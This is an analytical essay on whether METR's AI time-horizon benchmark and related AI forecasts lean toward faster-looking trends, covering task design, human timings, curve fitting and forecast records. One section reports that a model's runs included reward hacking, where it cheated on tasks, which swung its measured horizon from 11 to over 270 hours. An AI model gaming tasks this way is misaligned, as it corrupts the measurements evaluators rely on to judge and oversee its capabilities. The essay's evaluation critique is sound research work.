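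The evidence is still too limited and fragile to settle whether researchers' views shape their choices. Only nine of the 71 teams opposed immigration, and because the researchers' opinions were not randomly assigned, something else about them could explain the pattern.

The football experiment was also inconclusive. Team leaders' initial beliefs correlated with their eventual results at 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The margin of error ran from −0.25 to 0.49, which is compatible with no influence or a substantial one. Their final beliefs correlated more strongly with their results, at about 0.4, which suggests that they were learning from the data. With 29 teams, only a correlation above roughly 0.37 would have been statistically significant. Far fewer than 29 groups publish AI trends, so the same kind of test among them could detect only a very large effect.

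Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about how people judge results. Borjas and Breznau describe one in which Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists one of two manuscripts, identical except for whether they reported that student activists who had occupied a campus building had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript higher when it reported higher well-being among the activists. Finseraas and colleagues found something similar when Norwegian researchers assessed a fictitious study whose conclusion varied at random. If the people who review an AI trend share its makers' worldview, they may unknowingly examine a welcome result less strictly.

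People also check their own work unevenly. In another randomised experiment, applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation took a programming test in which one simple coding mistake led to either an expected or an unexpected result. Those who made the mistake were almost 20% more likely to catch it when the result was unexpected. An honest group with this habit could overstate a trend by rechecking only the results that look too slow, so a second group that expects slower progress would be a useful check.

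### Sponsors, inventors and official forecasters

Medicine has the most evidence on financial interests and results. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The company-funded studies had favourable effectiveness results about 27% more often and favourable overall conclusions about 34% more often. Standard quality checks did not explain the difference, since company-funded studies did about as well on them as the others and somewhat better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment).

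Part of the gap could be innocent, because companies may pay for trials mainly when they expect a drug to work. But a sponsor can also choose a weak competitor, an awkward dose or a convenient outcome, and still run the trial flawlessly. Similarly, an AI measure could be biased by its choice of tasks and still pass every check on how carefully the group ran it. The comparison is weaker for financial pressure, because a drug company earns money from a favourable trial, as a developer might from a high score for its own model, while a group funded by donations has nothing to sell in that sense.

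Psychotherapy research offers a closer match, because the researchers who test a therapy have often invented it or trained in it. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder et al., 2013) reviewed 30 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and found a correlation of about 0.26 between researchers' preference for a therapy and how well it did in their trials. This is a moderate effect that would account for about 7% of the variation in results. Causation could also run the other way, since researchers may come to prefer therapies that work.

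The inventor of a therapy may know best how to deliver it but may also deliver the competing treatment with less conviction. METR invented the time horizon metric and has a similar mix of expertise and attachment. Trials can reduce the problem by including supporters of each treatment in the research team. Similarly, a group of AI evaluators could invite a known sceptic to help choose its tasks.

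Governments forecast their own finances and have reason to want optimistic forecasts, since an expected surplus makes it easier to avoid unpopular taxes and spending cuts. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel examined 33 countries and found that official forecasts of the budget balance were too favourable by an average of 0.2% of national income one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Frankel reports that official forecasts in Chile, where independent panels of experts supply the key assumptions about the economy and the price of copper, have not shown the same optimism.

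Errors that grow with the forecast's distance matter for AI because the most widely quoted dates are several years away. Chile's example also suggests a fairly cheap remedy, in which one group measures the trend and a separate panel sets the assumptions for extending it. The incentives differ, though, because a finance ministry has reason to push its forecast in the same direction every year, while an AI forecaster's rewards can favor either direction.

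*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) compared analysts' recommendations of newly listed shares. Shares did worse after a "buy" recommendation from the bank that had managed the company's share offering than after one from an unconnected firm. The bank had fees and a client relationship to protect, but it may also have sincerely overrated a company it had already chosen to support. Analysts at competing firms can cover the same share, so investors can compare a conflicted recommendation with others. That comparison is much harder for forecasts of AI progress that rely on the time horizon, because most of them share a single source.

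### Missions that pull in opposite directions

The evidence that a sense of mission biases research is weaker than the evidence that money does. Cope and Allison (2010) introduced the term "white hat bias" for the distortion of research in the service of ends that people regard as righteous. Their examples came from obesity research. They found that most papers citing two studies on sugary drinks described the findings misleadingly, usually in a way that made the case against the drinks look stronger. The researchers citing the studies had no product to sell, and many presumably believed they were protecting children's health.

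Cope and Allison's citation evidence concerns how people retell a result, not how they produce it. A trend measure can also be distorted in the retelling. A group might qualify its doubling time carefully, and campaigners who share its concerns might then quote the number without the qualifications. The fault would then lie with the campaigners, even if the group benefits from the attention.

Climate scientists have an urgent warning to give, yet their forecasts have often understated the changes they warn about. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared past projections with what had happened since and found that scientists had tended to underestimate several changes, including sea level rise and the loss of Arctic sea ice. They explained this by saying that scientific norms reward restraint, and that researchers who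 expect accusations of alarmism take extra care to avoid them.

An AI evaluator that expects hostile readers could become cautious for the same reason, and METR has critics. But climate assessments need broad agreement across a large international community, which favours moderate projections, while a small nonprofit can publish a steep trend without first persuading thousands of colleagues. Climate scientists also check their projections against satellite and tide-gauge measurements, whereas METR judges the outcomes of its own forecasts.

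## Whether METR's time-horizon choices lean toward a faster trend

No instrument measures AI progress directly, but METR publishes enough data and code for outsiders to redo part of its analysis. Its design choices could make the results more striking by raising the level, so that every model appears to manage longer tasks, or by steepening the slope, which shortens the doubling time. Most criticism of METR concerns the level, while forecasts of distant milestones depend mainly on the slope.

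### The tasks

According to Second Thoughts, METR combined three sets of tasks because no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and hard enough for the models of 2025. Witkin counts 66 single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds, 97 HCAST tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven long research tasks from RE-Bench. The results for tasks between a minute and five hours long depend almost entirely on HCAST.

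Witkin's first objection is that the tasks are too tidy. A program scores each one, no other agents are involved, the situation seldom changes while the model works, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. METR's researchers listed these differences from real work themselves and rated the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors. None of the models they tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues there is a strong case for making that the headline result.

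METR accepts much of this. It warns on its methods page that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Tidy tasks would make the trend look faster than progress on ordinary work only if they inflated newer models' time horizons proportionally more than older models'. That could happen as developers do more training that rewards correct answers on tasks a program can check, which they already use heavily. In METR's January note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's authors says this training makes it hard to build automatically scored tasks that do not overestimate real-world performance. Refitting METR's data cannot rule out this bias, because the data come from tidy, automatically scored tasks.

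OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check, because it estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that need two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that need four to eight. If three and six hours are typical lengths, fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's latest estimate, from November. Two points per curve are thin evidence, and researchers may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some progress. Still, critics of tidy tasks would expect the trend in OpenAI's data to be slower than METR's.

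Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap in the level. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes inside Google. Estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times higher. Those higher figures come from a rule of thumb, not from METR's own measurements. The rule links METR's horizons to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, and assumes that the horizon doubles with about every five points on the index. If the rule is off by five points for the newest models, the gap halves or doubles. Naam also notes that an expert in the relevant field might need only a tenth of the time METR records for a task, which could account for much of the gap.

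Witkin's second objection is that models may have seen some of the answers. About 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 families of similar tasks that METR used. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Newer models generally train on more data, so leaked answers would probably help them more and steepen the trend. The METR author's note does not address this objection. METR could test it fairly easily by recomputing the doubling time without the 11 families that have public solutions.

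### The people who timed the tasks

HCAST's builders recruited 140 engineers, mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees. The engineers made 563 attempts, and METR used 286 successful ones for its 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Witkin calls it "unscientific in the extreme" to generalise from so few people in one social network.

He is right if the aim is to estimate how long software engineers in general would take. Measuring a trend requires less. The METR author says consistency mattered most, and if every time is off by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. Recruiting unusually fast people would also make the chart less striking, because their times make the tasks look shorter.

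Witkin suspects that the pay encouraged engineers to work slowly, since they earned $50 to $100 an hour. But they also received bonuses for succeeding and for beating everyone else's time. At $75 an hour, on a task that takes four hours on average, an extra hour of work earned $75, while finishing first earned a bonus of $300. Taking an extra hour therefore raised an engineer's expected pay only if it reduced their chance of finishing first by less than 25 percentage points. The scheme could have pushed recorded times either way, and timing a second group paid a fixed fee would show which.

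Two other choices clearly lowered the horizons. METR drops failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. If one engineer finishes in two hours and two others give up after six, METR records two hours, although the typical engineer evidently needs more than six. METR also averages human times with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than the ordinary average does.

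The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked this part of the analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting the failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between engineers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the margins of error by 14%. AI wrote nearly all of the code, but the code is public, so anyone can rerun it.

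These results largely refute Witkin's objection to the sample for the trend's slope, but largely confirm it for the level. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, and has asked METR for the data. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, so recent models should have longer horizons and the true trend would be faster than METR's.

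The error could also go the other way, because METR has no human timings for most of the longer tasks and relies on estimates. The METR author argues that this hardly matters, since the tasks span a 10,000-fold range of lengths, or about 13 doublings. A twofold error that built up steadily across that range would add or remove only one doubling, changing a seven-month doubling time by around half a month. But the author credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that errors on long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

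If METR had overestimated the length of only the long tasks by a factor of two, the error would barely affect the trend since 2019 but would explain much of the recent speed-up. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, a horizon of 40 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of 12 hours. That is a doubling every 3.4 months. Correcting the error would cut the later horizon to six hours and lengthen the doubling time to 4.4 months.

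### The success rate and the curve behind it

METR's headline horizon uses a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is far shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 reached a record 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models.

Part of the contrast comes from METR's logistic curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, one for position and one for steepness. On a scale where each step doubles the task length, the curve is symmetrical around the 50% point. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about one-eleventh of its 50% horizon, so the curve puts its 20% horizon at about 11 times the 50% horizon, or roughly 52 hours. The suite had no tasks of that length. A model that improves only on the longest tasks also makes the curve flatter, which can lower its 80% horizon even if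 it does no worse on short tasks. The METR author acknowledges this flaw and says a more flexible curve would be better, but METR has too few tasks to fit one.

Using a 50% success rate makes the level of the time horizon more striking, though 50% is also the easiest point to estimate from a small task suite. METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons and says their trends are very similar over the long run.

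A mistake in this step also inflated some results. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected its use of regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following a small amount of data too closely. METR reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) that the fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The uncorrected figures had made the trend look slightly too fast. If the latest model's horizon fell by the full 20% and the horizons of early 2024 models stayed the same, a doubling time of 89 days would become about 92.

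### The shape of the trend and its starting date

METR fits an exponential trend to its time horizons, which assumes a constant doubling time. Its 2025 paper compared this with a linear trend, in which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbolic trend, in which growth speeds up until the horizon becomes infinite at a particular date. The exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than either. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it sees no sign of a slowdown and says that small differences in the data would give wildly different ceilings. The exponential is a middle option, since a hyperbolic trend would be more alarming and a linear one much less so.

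The estimated trend depends heavily on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 88.6 days for models since 2024. At these rates, the time horizon grows about 3.6-fold, 7-fold or 17-fold in a year. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, models would reach a horizon of one working month in about 33, 22 or 15 months.

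Starting from the earliest date carries the least risk of mistaking a lucky run of releases for a trend, but it averages over a period in which developers changed how they train models. Starting from the latest date captures the current pace but depends on the least reliable measurements. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from the January update that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth means a doubling time of 110 days, a fifth slower than METR's figure since 2024, although the post relies on METR's own results. The post forecasts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets.

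Errors in the early models' horizons could also shift the trend. The METR author says it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. If the trend depended only on GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out six years later with a horizon of about 50 minutes, the doubling time would be 5.7 months using half a second and 7.2 months using three seconds. METR's fit uses many models in between, so the real effect is smaller.

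METR's original headline used the longest series, whose starting date gave the least striking trend of those available. METR also reported the acceleration. According to Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, it found in April 2025 that AI was improving even faster than it had reported a month earlier. The faster rate then became the familiar one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months.

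### Cheating runs and the limit of the suite

In June 2026, METR's treatment of reward hacking mattered more than any of its other choices. Its post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating runs were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes.

Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours four months earlier. If GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, the frontier horizon had not grown in that time, whereas a horizon of 71 hours would mean it had doubled about every six or seven weeks.

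Counting cheating runs as failures is the natural rule, because the model did not do what METR asked, but it may underestimate a model that could have finished the task honestly. Excluding those runs can overstate a model's ability, because it probably cheats most on tasks it cannot do. Counting them as successes is the hardest choice to defend. METR did not consider any of its June figures robust.

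The two higher figures are also far beyond what the suite could measure. METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable because the strongest models solve some of its hardest tasks, leaving too few that they fail. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". If o1's 40 minutes is treated as exact, the lower end would mean a doubling every 4.8 months since o1, and the upper end a doubling every 2.1 months. Lee therefore argues that nobody can tell whether the recent acceleration is real or a statistical artifact.

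### A direction audit

A direction audit pairs each of a group's design choices with a defensible alternative and counts how often the group chose the more striking option. The table does this for eight of METR's choices.

| Choice | METR's headline | Alternative | More striking | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 80% | METR's | About 11-fold for Claude Opus 4.5 |
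| People timed | Skilled outsiders new to the task | Experts who know the field or project | METR's | Perhaps up to tenfold |
| Kind of task | Tidy, scored by a program | Messier, judged by people | METR's | Large for the level, unknown for the slope |
| Field | Mostly software and research | Visual computer use | METR's | 40- to 100-fold |
| Failed human attempts | Dropped | Counted | Alternative | 28–47% |
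| Averaging of human times | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Alternative | About 25% |
| Starting date | 2019 | 2024 | Alternative | Doubling in 196.5 or 88.6 days |
| Cheating runs | Failures | Successes | Alternative | 11.3 or over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol |

METR took the more striking option in four of eight cases. The table omits the growth curve because it has alternatives that are more striking and others that are less so. It also omits the estimated times for long tasks because nobody knows whether they are too high or too low.

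A sign test gives the probability of such a count arising by chance. If METR ignored how striking the results would be, and was equally likely to pick either option each time, its eight choices would resemble eight coin tosses. Of the 256 equally likely outcomes, eight have exactly seven heads and one has eight, so the chance of at least seven is 9/256, or about 0.035. Seven striking choices out of eight would therefore look suspicious by the usual 5% standard. Coin tosses would give four out of eight on average.

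The test can badly mislead, however, because design choices are rarely independent. A group that chooses self-contained software tasks has also largely decided on the field, the scoring and who can do the timing. If five of eight choices always went together and only the other three varied freely, the chance of at least seven striking choices would be 25% instead of 3.5%.

Whoever draws up the list can also change the count a great deal without changing any facts. METR's researchers described five ways in which their tasks are tidier than real ones, and a critic could give each its own row, making eight striking choices out of 12. The critic might then drop the two rows about human times because their effects are small, and the row about cheating because it matters for few models. The count would then be eight out of nine, with a probability of about 0.02. A defender could merge the kind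 of task, the field and the people timed into one decision, and report two out of six.

Counting the choices also ignores the size of their effects. The four choices that favour METR's headline mostly affect the level more than the small adjustments to human times do. METR's published horizons are therefore longer than most defensible alternatives would make them for ordinary work, as METR says on its methods page. The starting date and the treatment of cheating have the clearest effects on the slope, and METR took the less striking option on both. The kind of task may well favour a faster trend, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

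### Whether the chart deserves any weight

Witkin draws a stronger conclusion than the reanalysis supports. In a discussion below his article in the AI publication Transformer, a reader argued that the chart clearly contains some information, so it should have more than zero influence on people's views. Witkin replied that he meant exactly zero. He accepted that the chart is decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering, but said it was too noisy to tell how much or how fast.

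The noise in the human times does not make the trend look faster, because the doubling time barely changes when ErnestScribbler includes it. Witkin's case against the slope therefore depends on the tidy tasks and the leaked answers, where his argument is better. The reader pointed to METR's follow-up study, which found similar exponential trends in other fields. Witkin answered that many of the tests in that study also use guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that developers train their models hard for all of them. If the tests share these flaws, the similar trends are weaker evidence for METR's slope than they appear.

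Marcus objects to rating a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. He praises the care that went into the tasks and the technical report, but faults METR's blog and tweets for dropping the report's qualifications. A result from OpenAI supports his doubt about human time. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. The METR author mentions this result but does not know why it happens. Across METR's own tasks, models do succeed less often as human time rises, so the scale works there but may not work elsewhere.

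### The update of November 2026

METR released a new version of its task suite on 20 November 2026 and presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that would take people much longer than the old ones, which addresses the 16-hour limit. It also includes more open-ended work relevant to automating AI research, which addresses the complaint that METR tests only what a program can check.

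For tasks with checkable answers, the new design made progress look greater. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Whether this is an acceleration depends on the comparison, since January's figures imply a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023 but 2.9 months for models since 2024.

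The open-ended tasks made models look less capable. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

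METR has prominently reported results that make AI look weaker, which a group interested only in a striking trend would have little reason to do. But these results do not slow the trend. Grading work against a standard does not produce a doubling time, and there are few judgment tasks, so the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate still come from tasks with checkable answers.

The update also leaves more to METR's discretion. Faisal reports that most human times in the new suite are estimates, a weakness Witkin criticised in other benchmarks. If the estimates were right for short tasks but twice the true length for week-long tasks, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months over two years would correspond to a true one of 4.2 months. If the week-long estimates were half the true length, the true doubling time would be 3.1 months. Outsiders cannot check these estimates against recorded times,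 and the grades for evaluation design are even harder to check because they depend on what METR's staff find useful.

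## What forecast errors and unwelcome results reveal

Bias can also show up in a group's record. If a group gains from striking trends, we would expect it to forecast faster progress than later occurs and to keep quiet about findings that make progress look slow. Outsiders can test for the first by comparing dated forecasts with later measurements. The second is harder to test because outsiders cannot see unpublished results.

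One overshoot would be weak evidence of bias, since honest forecasters miss in both directions. Frankel's evidence on government budget forecasts was persuasive because they were too optimistic on average across 33 countries. AI forecasters have a record of only a few years.

### METR's 2025 trend, one year on

METR's 2025 paper put the doubling time of AI time horizons at 207 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's larger suite of January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, which is 1.67 doublings at the paper's rate and gives an expected horizon of 60 × 2^1.67, or about 190 minutes. METR measured about 12 hours, nearly four times as long. At the paper's rate, a 12-hour horizon would have arrived in March 2027, 13 months later than it did.

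The same calculation works for two models released in between, using the rounded horizons that Lee gives.

| Model | Release | Forecast from the 2025 trend | METR's measurement | Measurement ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | About 3 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 2.6 hours | About 6 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | About 12 hours | 3.8 |

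The measurements are noisy. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which he remembered as 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. But the later figure was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66, and that interval is still entirely above the forecast of 3.2 hours.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR says its margins of error have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was two hours, the forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 rises to 6.4 hours, inside the interval. METR also notes that the models' errors are correlated, so comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual figures. The trend very probably undershot, but it is unclear by how much.

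Some readers thought the projection in METR's paper was sobering, and Second Thoughts took the paper as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of the time. These reactions count against the suspicion that METR inflated its headline doubling time in 2025.

METR's low forecast doesn't completely clear it of exaggeration, because even an exaggerated forecast can be too low in an unusually fast year. Suppose METR's honest estimate of the doubling time had been ten months and it had shortened this to seven. The honest forecast for February 2026 would have been about 2.2 hours, so the exaggerated forecast would have been closer to what METR eventually measured.

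Many people with no stake in METR's chart also underestimated AI progress. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 significantly exceeded its author's expectations, and that Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) calls his own explanation of why people were becoming more bearish about AI perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people who drew dramatic conclusions from METR's trend, but its author conceded the point in a 2026 edit.

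When nearly all forecasters err in the same direction, the error is due more to what happened that year than to any one forecaster. The three models in the table also came from a single period of rapid progress, so their forecast errors count as closer to one independent error than three.

### The AI Futures Project's changes of mind

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, from April 2025, erred the other way, at least at first. In February 2026 the project estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so two years of the scenario would take about three years in reality. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used that figure to place the full automation of coding in 2028.

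A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog posted an OpenAI model's re-estimate for March, which was 70%, with a range of 60% to 80%. An AI's opinion is weak evidence, but the spread gives some idea of how much judgment goes into such a grade. The AI Futures Project also chose which of its own predictions to grade and how to combine them, so it produced the 65% by grading itself. *AI 2027* is one detailed story, not a middle estimate, so slower progress than it describes is not quite the same as a forecast error.

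Still, a group eager for striking results would be unlikely to publicize that its famous scenario was running late. It would also be unlikely to publish the revision in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025). The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, in significant part because it included a smaller speedup of AI research from AI before that point.

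In November 2026 the group reversed itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given even odds of it happening before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If that is right, they say, AI is speeding up its own development five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the fastest version of their August model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance.

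So the group overshot in 2025 and undershot in 2026, and the new evidence contradicted the assumption the group had cut in December. Overreaction to the latest news would fit that record better than a steady preference for striking forecasts. The November post appeared five days after METR's report, with a warning that it had been written in a hurry and might contain modelling errors. The group might have taken longer over a report of slow progress, but no such report has appeared to test this.

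The two groups' errors are also not independent. Until August the AI Futures Project relied on METR's time horizon, and its November change rests mostly on another METR estimate, so any bias in METR's measurements can carry over into its forecasts even if its own reasoning is sound.

### A tilted ruler can confirm a tilted forecast

A forecast error is the gap between a prediction and an outcome, and METR measures the outcome for time horizon forecasts. Suppose horizons on ordinary work double every seven months, but measured horizons double every five because the test tasks suit newer models especially well. Over 35 months, the true horizon grows 32-fold and the measured one 128-fold. A group that extrapolates its own measurements will forecast 128-fold growth and then measure it, so its forecast error will be zero even though the true horizon grew only 32-fold.

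The test can therefore detect a bias only if the bias changes between the forecast and the outcome. This makes it harder to interpret METR's 2025 forecast, which was lower than the measured results. The forecast may have underestimated progress, or the measurements may have become more inflated as developers trained their models more heavily on tasks that a program can check. A group that wanted striking trends would not mind the second kind of error, since it could then announce an acceleration.

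Whether a forecast looks accurate also depends on how the measurer chooses to measure progress. In April 2026 Lee noted that if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months, models should manage week-long tasks in 2027. Starting from 12 hours in February, that rate gives about 25 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On METR's new suite, Astra's horizon was about 40 hours, a working week, so the extrapolation looks too slow. But if the suite's estimates of how long week-long tasks take humans are twice the true times, Astra's horizon is about 20 hours and the extrapolation was slightly too fast.

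Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the problem extends beyond any one suite. To tell whether AI progress is speeding up, one needs a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability, and that every available measure tracks something related to it but not identical. On this view, nobody can prove that a measure is undistorted, but it is possible to compare measures that different people made for different purposes. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, who study the evaluation of AI agents, similarly argue that agreement between evaluators with different approaches should raise confidence, while disagreement can expose vague definitions.

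### Naam's comparison with real work

OpenAI and Google have published estimates of how often AI agents succeed at tasks that company staff assign them. These estimates offer an outside check on METR and the AI Futures Project, although the companies are measuring their own products.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with benchmark-based estimates of roughly nine hours and six hours, respectively. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. His adjustment to OpenAI's figure raised it, which works against his own argument.

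A constant gap of any size would not change the doubling time. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied.

His gap in the level has fairly ordinary explanations. Without the tenfold difference he allows for between specialists and the people METR timed, the gap is three or four times. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR's January note gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an essay Epoch AI also published, cites a test of simple computer tasks that take people a median of 112 seconds. The best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40% of them, compared with about 73% for people. A short horizon on office work can therefore be compatible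 with a long one on METR's tasks, though it is a good reason not to apply METR's number to office work.

The growing gap is harder to explain away, but it depends heavily on using an 80% success rate. Curves of the type METR uses, fitted to the success rates OpenAI reported, gave a 50% horizon that doubled about every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose from about 13 minutes in March to 17 in October, a rate that would double it about every 19 months. Success improved mostly on long tasks, so the curve became flatter and its 80% point hardly moved.

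These 80% figures are rough because they come from extending the curve down to tasks far shorter than the two-to-eight-hour ones it is based on. But they are close to Naam's 16 minutes, and they suggest that he could have found a much smaller divergence at 50%. He also had a design choice to make, and choosing 80% gives the more striking contrast.

Even so, the 80% result is a problem for forecasts based on benchmarks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Naam's rule of thumb of five points per doubling, the 80% horizon should have doubled about every 3.7 months, but it seems to have grown several times more slowly on OpenAI's own research tasks.

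A change in what researchers ask agents to do could account for some of this. Agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but 25% of those to write code for running and serving models. If researchers gave them equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If researchers came to trust the agents more and gave them three coding assignments for every monitoring assignment, the rate would fall to about 39% without any agent getting worse. The mix could also have shifted toward monitoring, which would raise the rate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, not only from better models. OpenAI could remove this problem by running each new model on the same sample of past assignments.

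METR's own evidence on messy work suggests that the gap isn't growing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. But that comparison ended with the models of early 2025, so it can't show what happened once developers relied more heavily on training with checkable answers. Epoch AI has since reported a pattern closer to Naam's. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other work may not have accelerated in the same way.

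Naam's comparison also covers few companies. Google has released figures for only one period, and Anthropic has not published similarly detailed data. But the comparison is the best available outside evidence that progress on benchmarks is faster than progress on real work. This gap can arise without bad faith. Naam calls the people at METR and the AI Futures Project honest, and attributes the gap to the need for tasks that a machine can score.

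### The developer trial of 2025

METR itself produced the result that fits least well with its famous chart. 3Blue1Brown's *METR*, a profile on a mathematics channel's website, describes the randomised trial behind it. The 16 experienced open-source developers in the trial worked on large, mature software projects that they had known for five years on average. For each of 246 real issues (bugs to fix or features to add), METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools.

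The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to take 24% less time, and outside experts had predicted they would take 38% to 39% less.

Because the trial was randomised, METR had little discretion over the result. The trial found that AI slowed programmers down, which made AI look weaker only months after the time-horizon paper had made it look strong. A group that cared only about alarming people would have had a reason to bury that finding. But the finding was also surprising, which made it newsworthy, and people who study AI evaluation, such as Chen and colleagues, still cite it. The trial is therefore better evidence against a bias from METR's mission than against a bias from wanting media attention.

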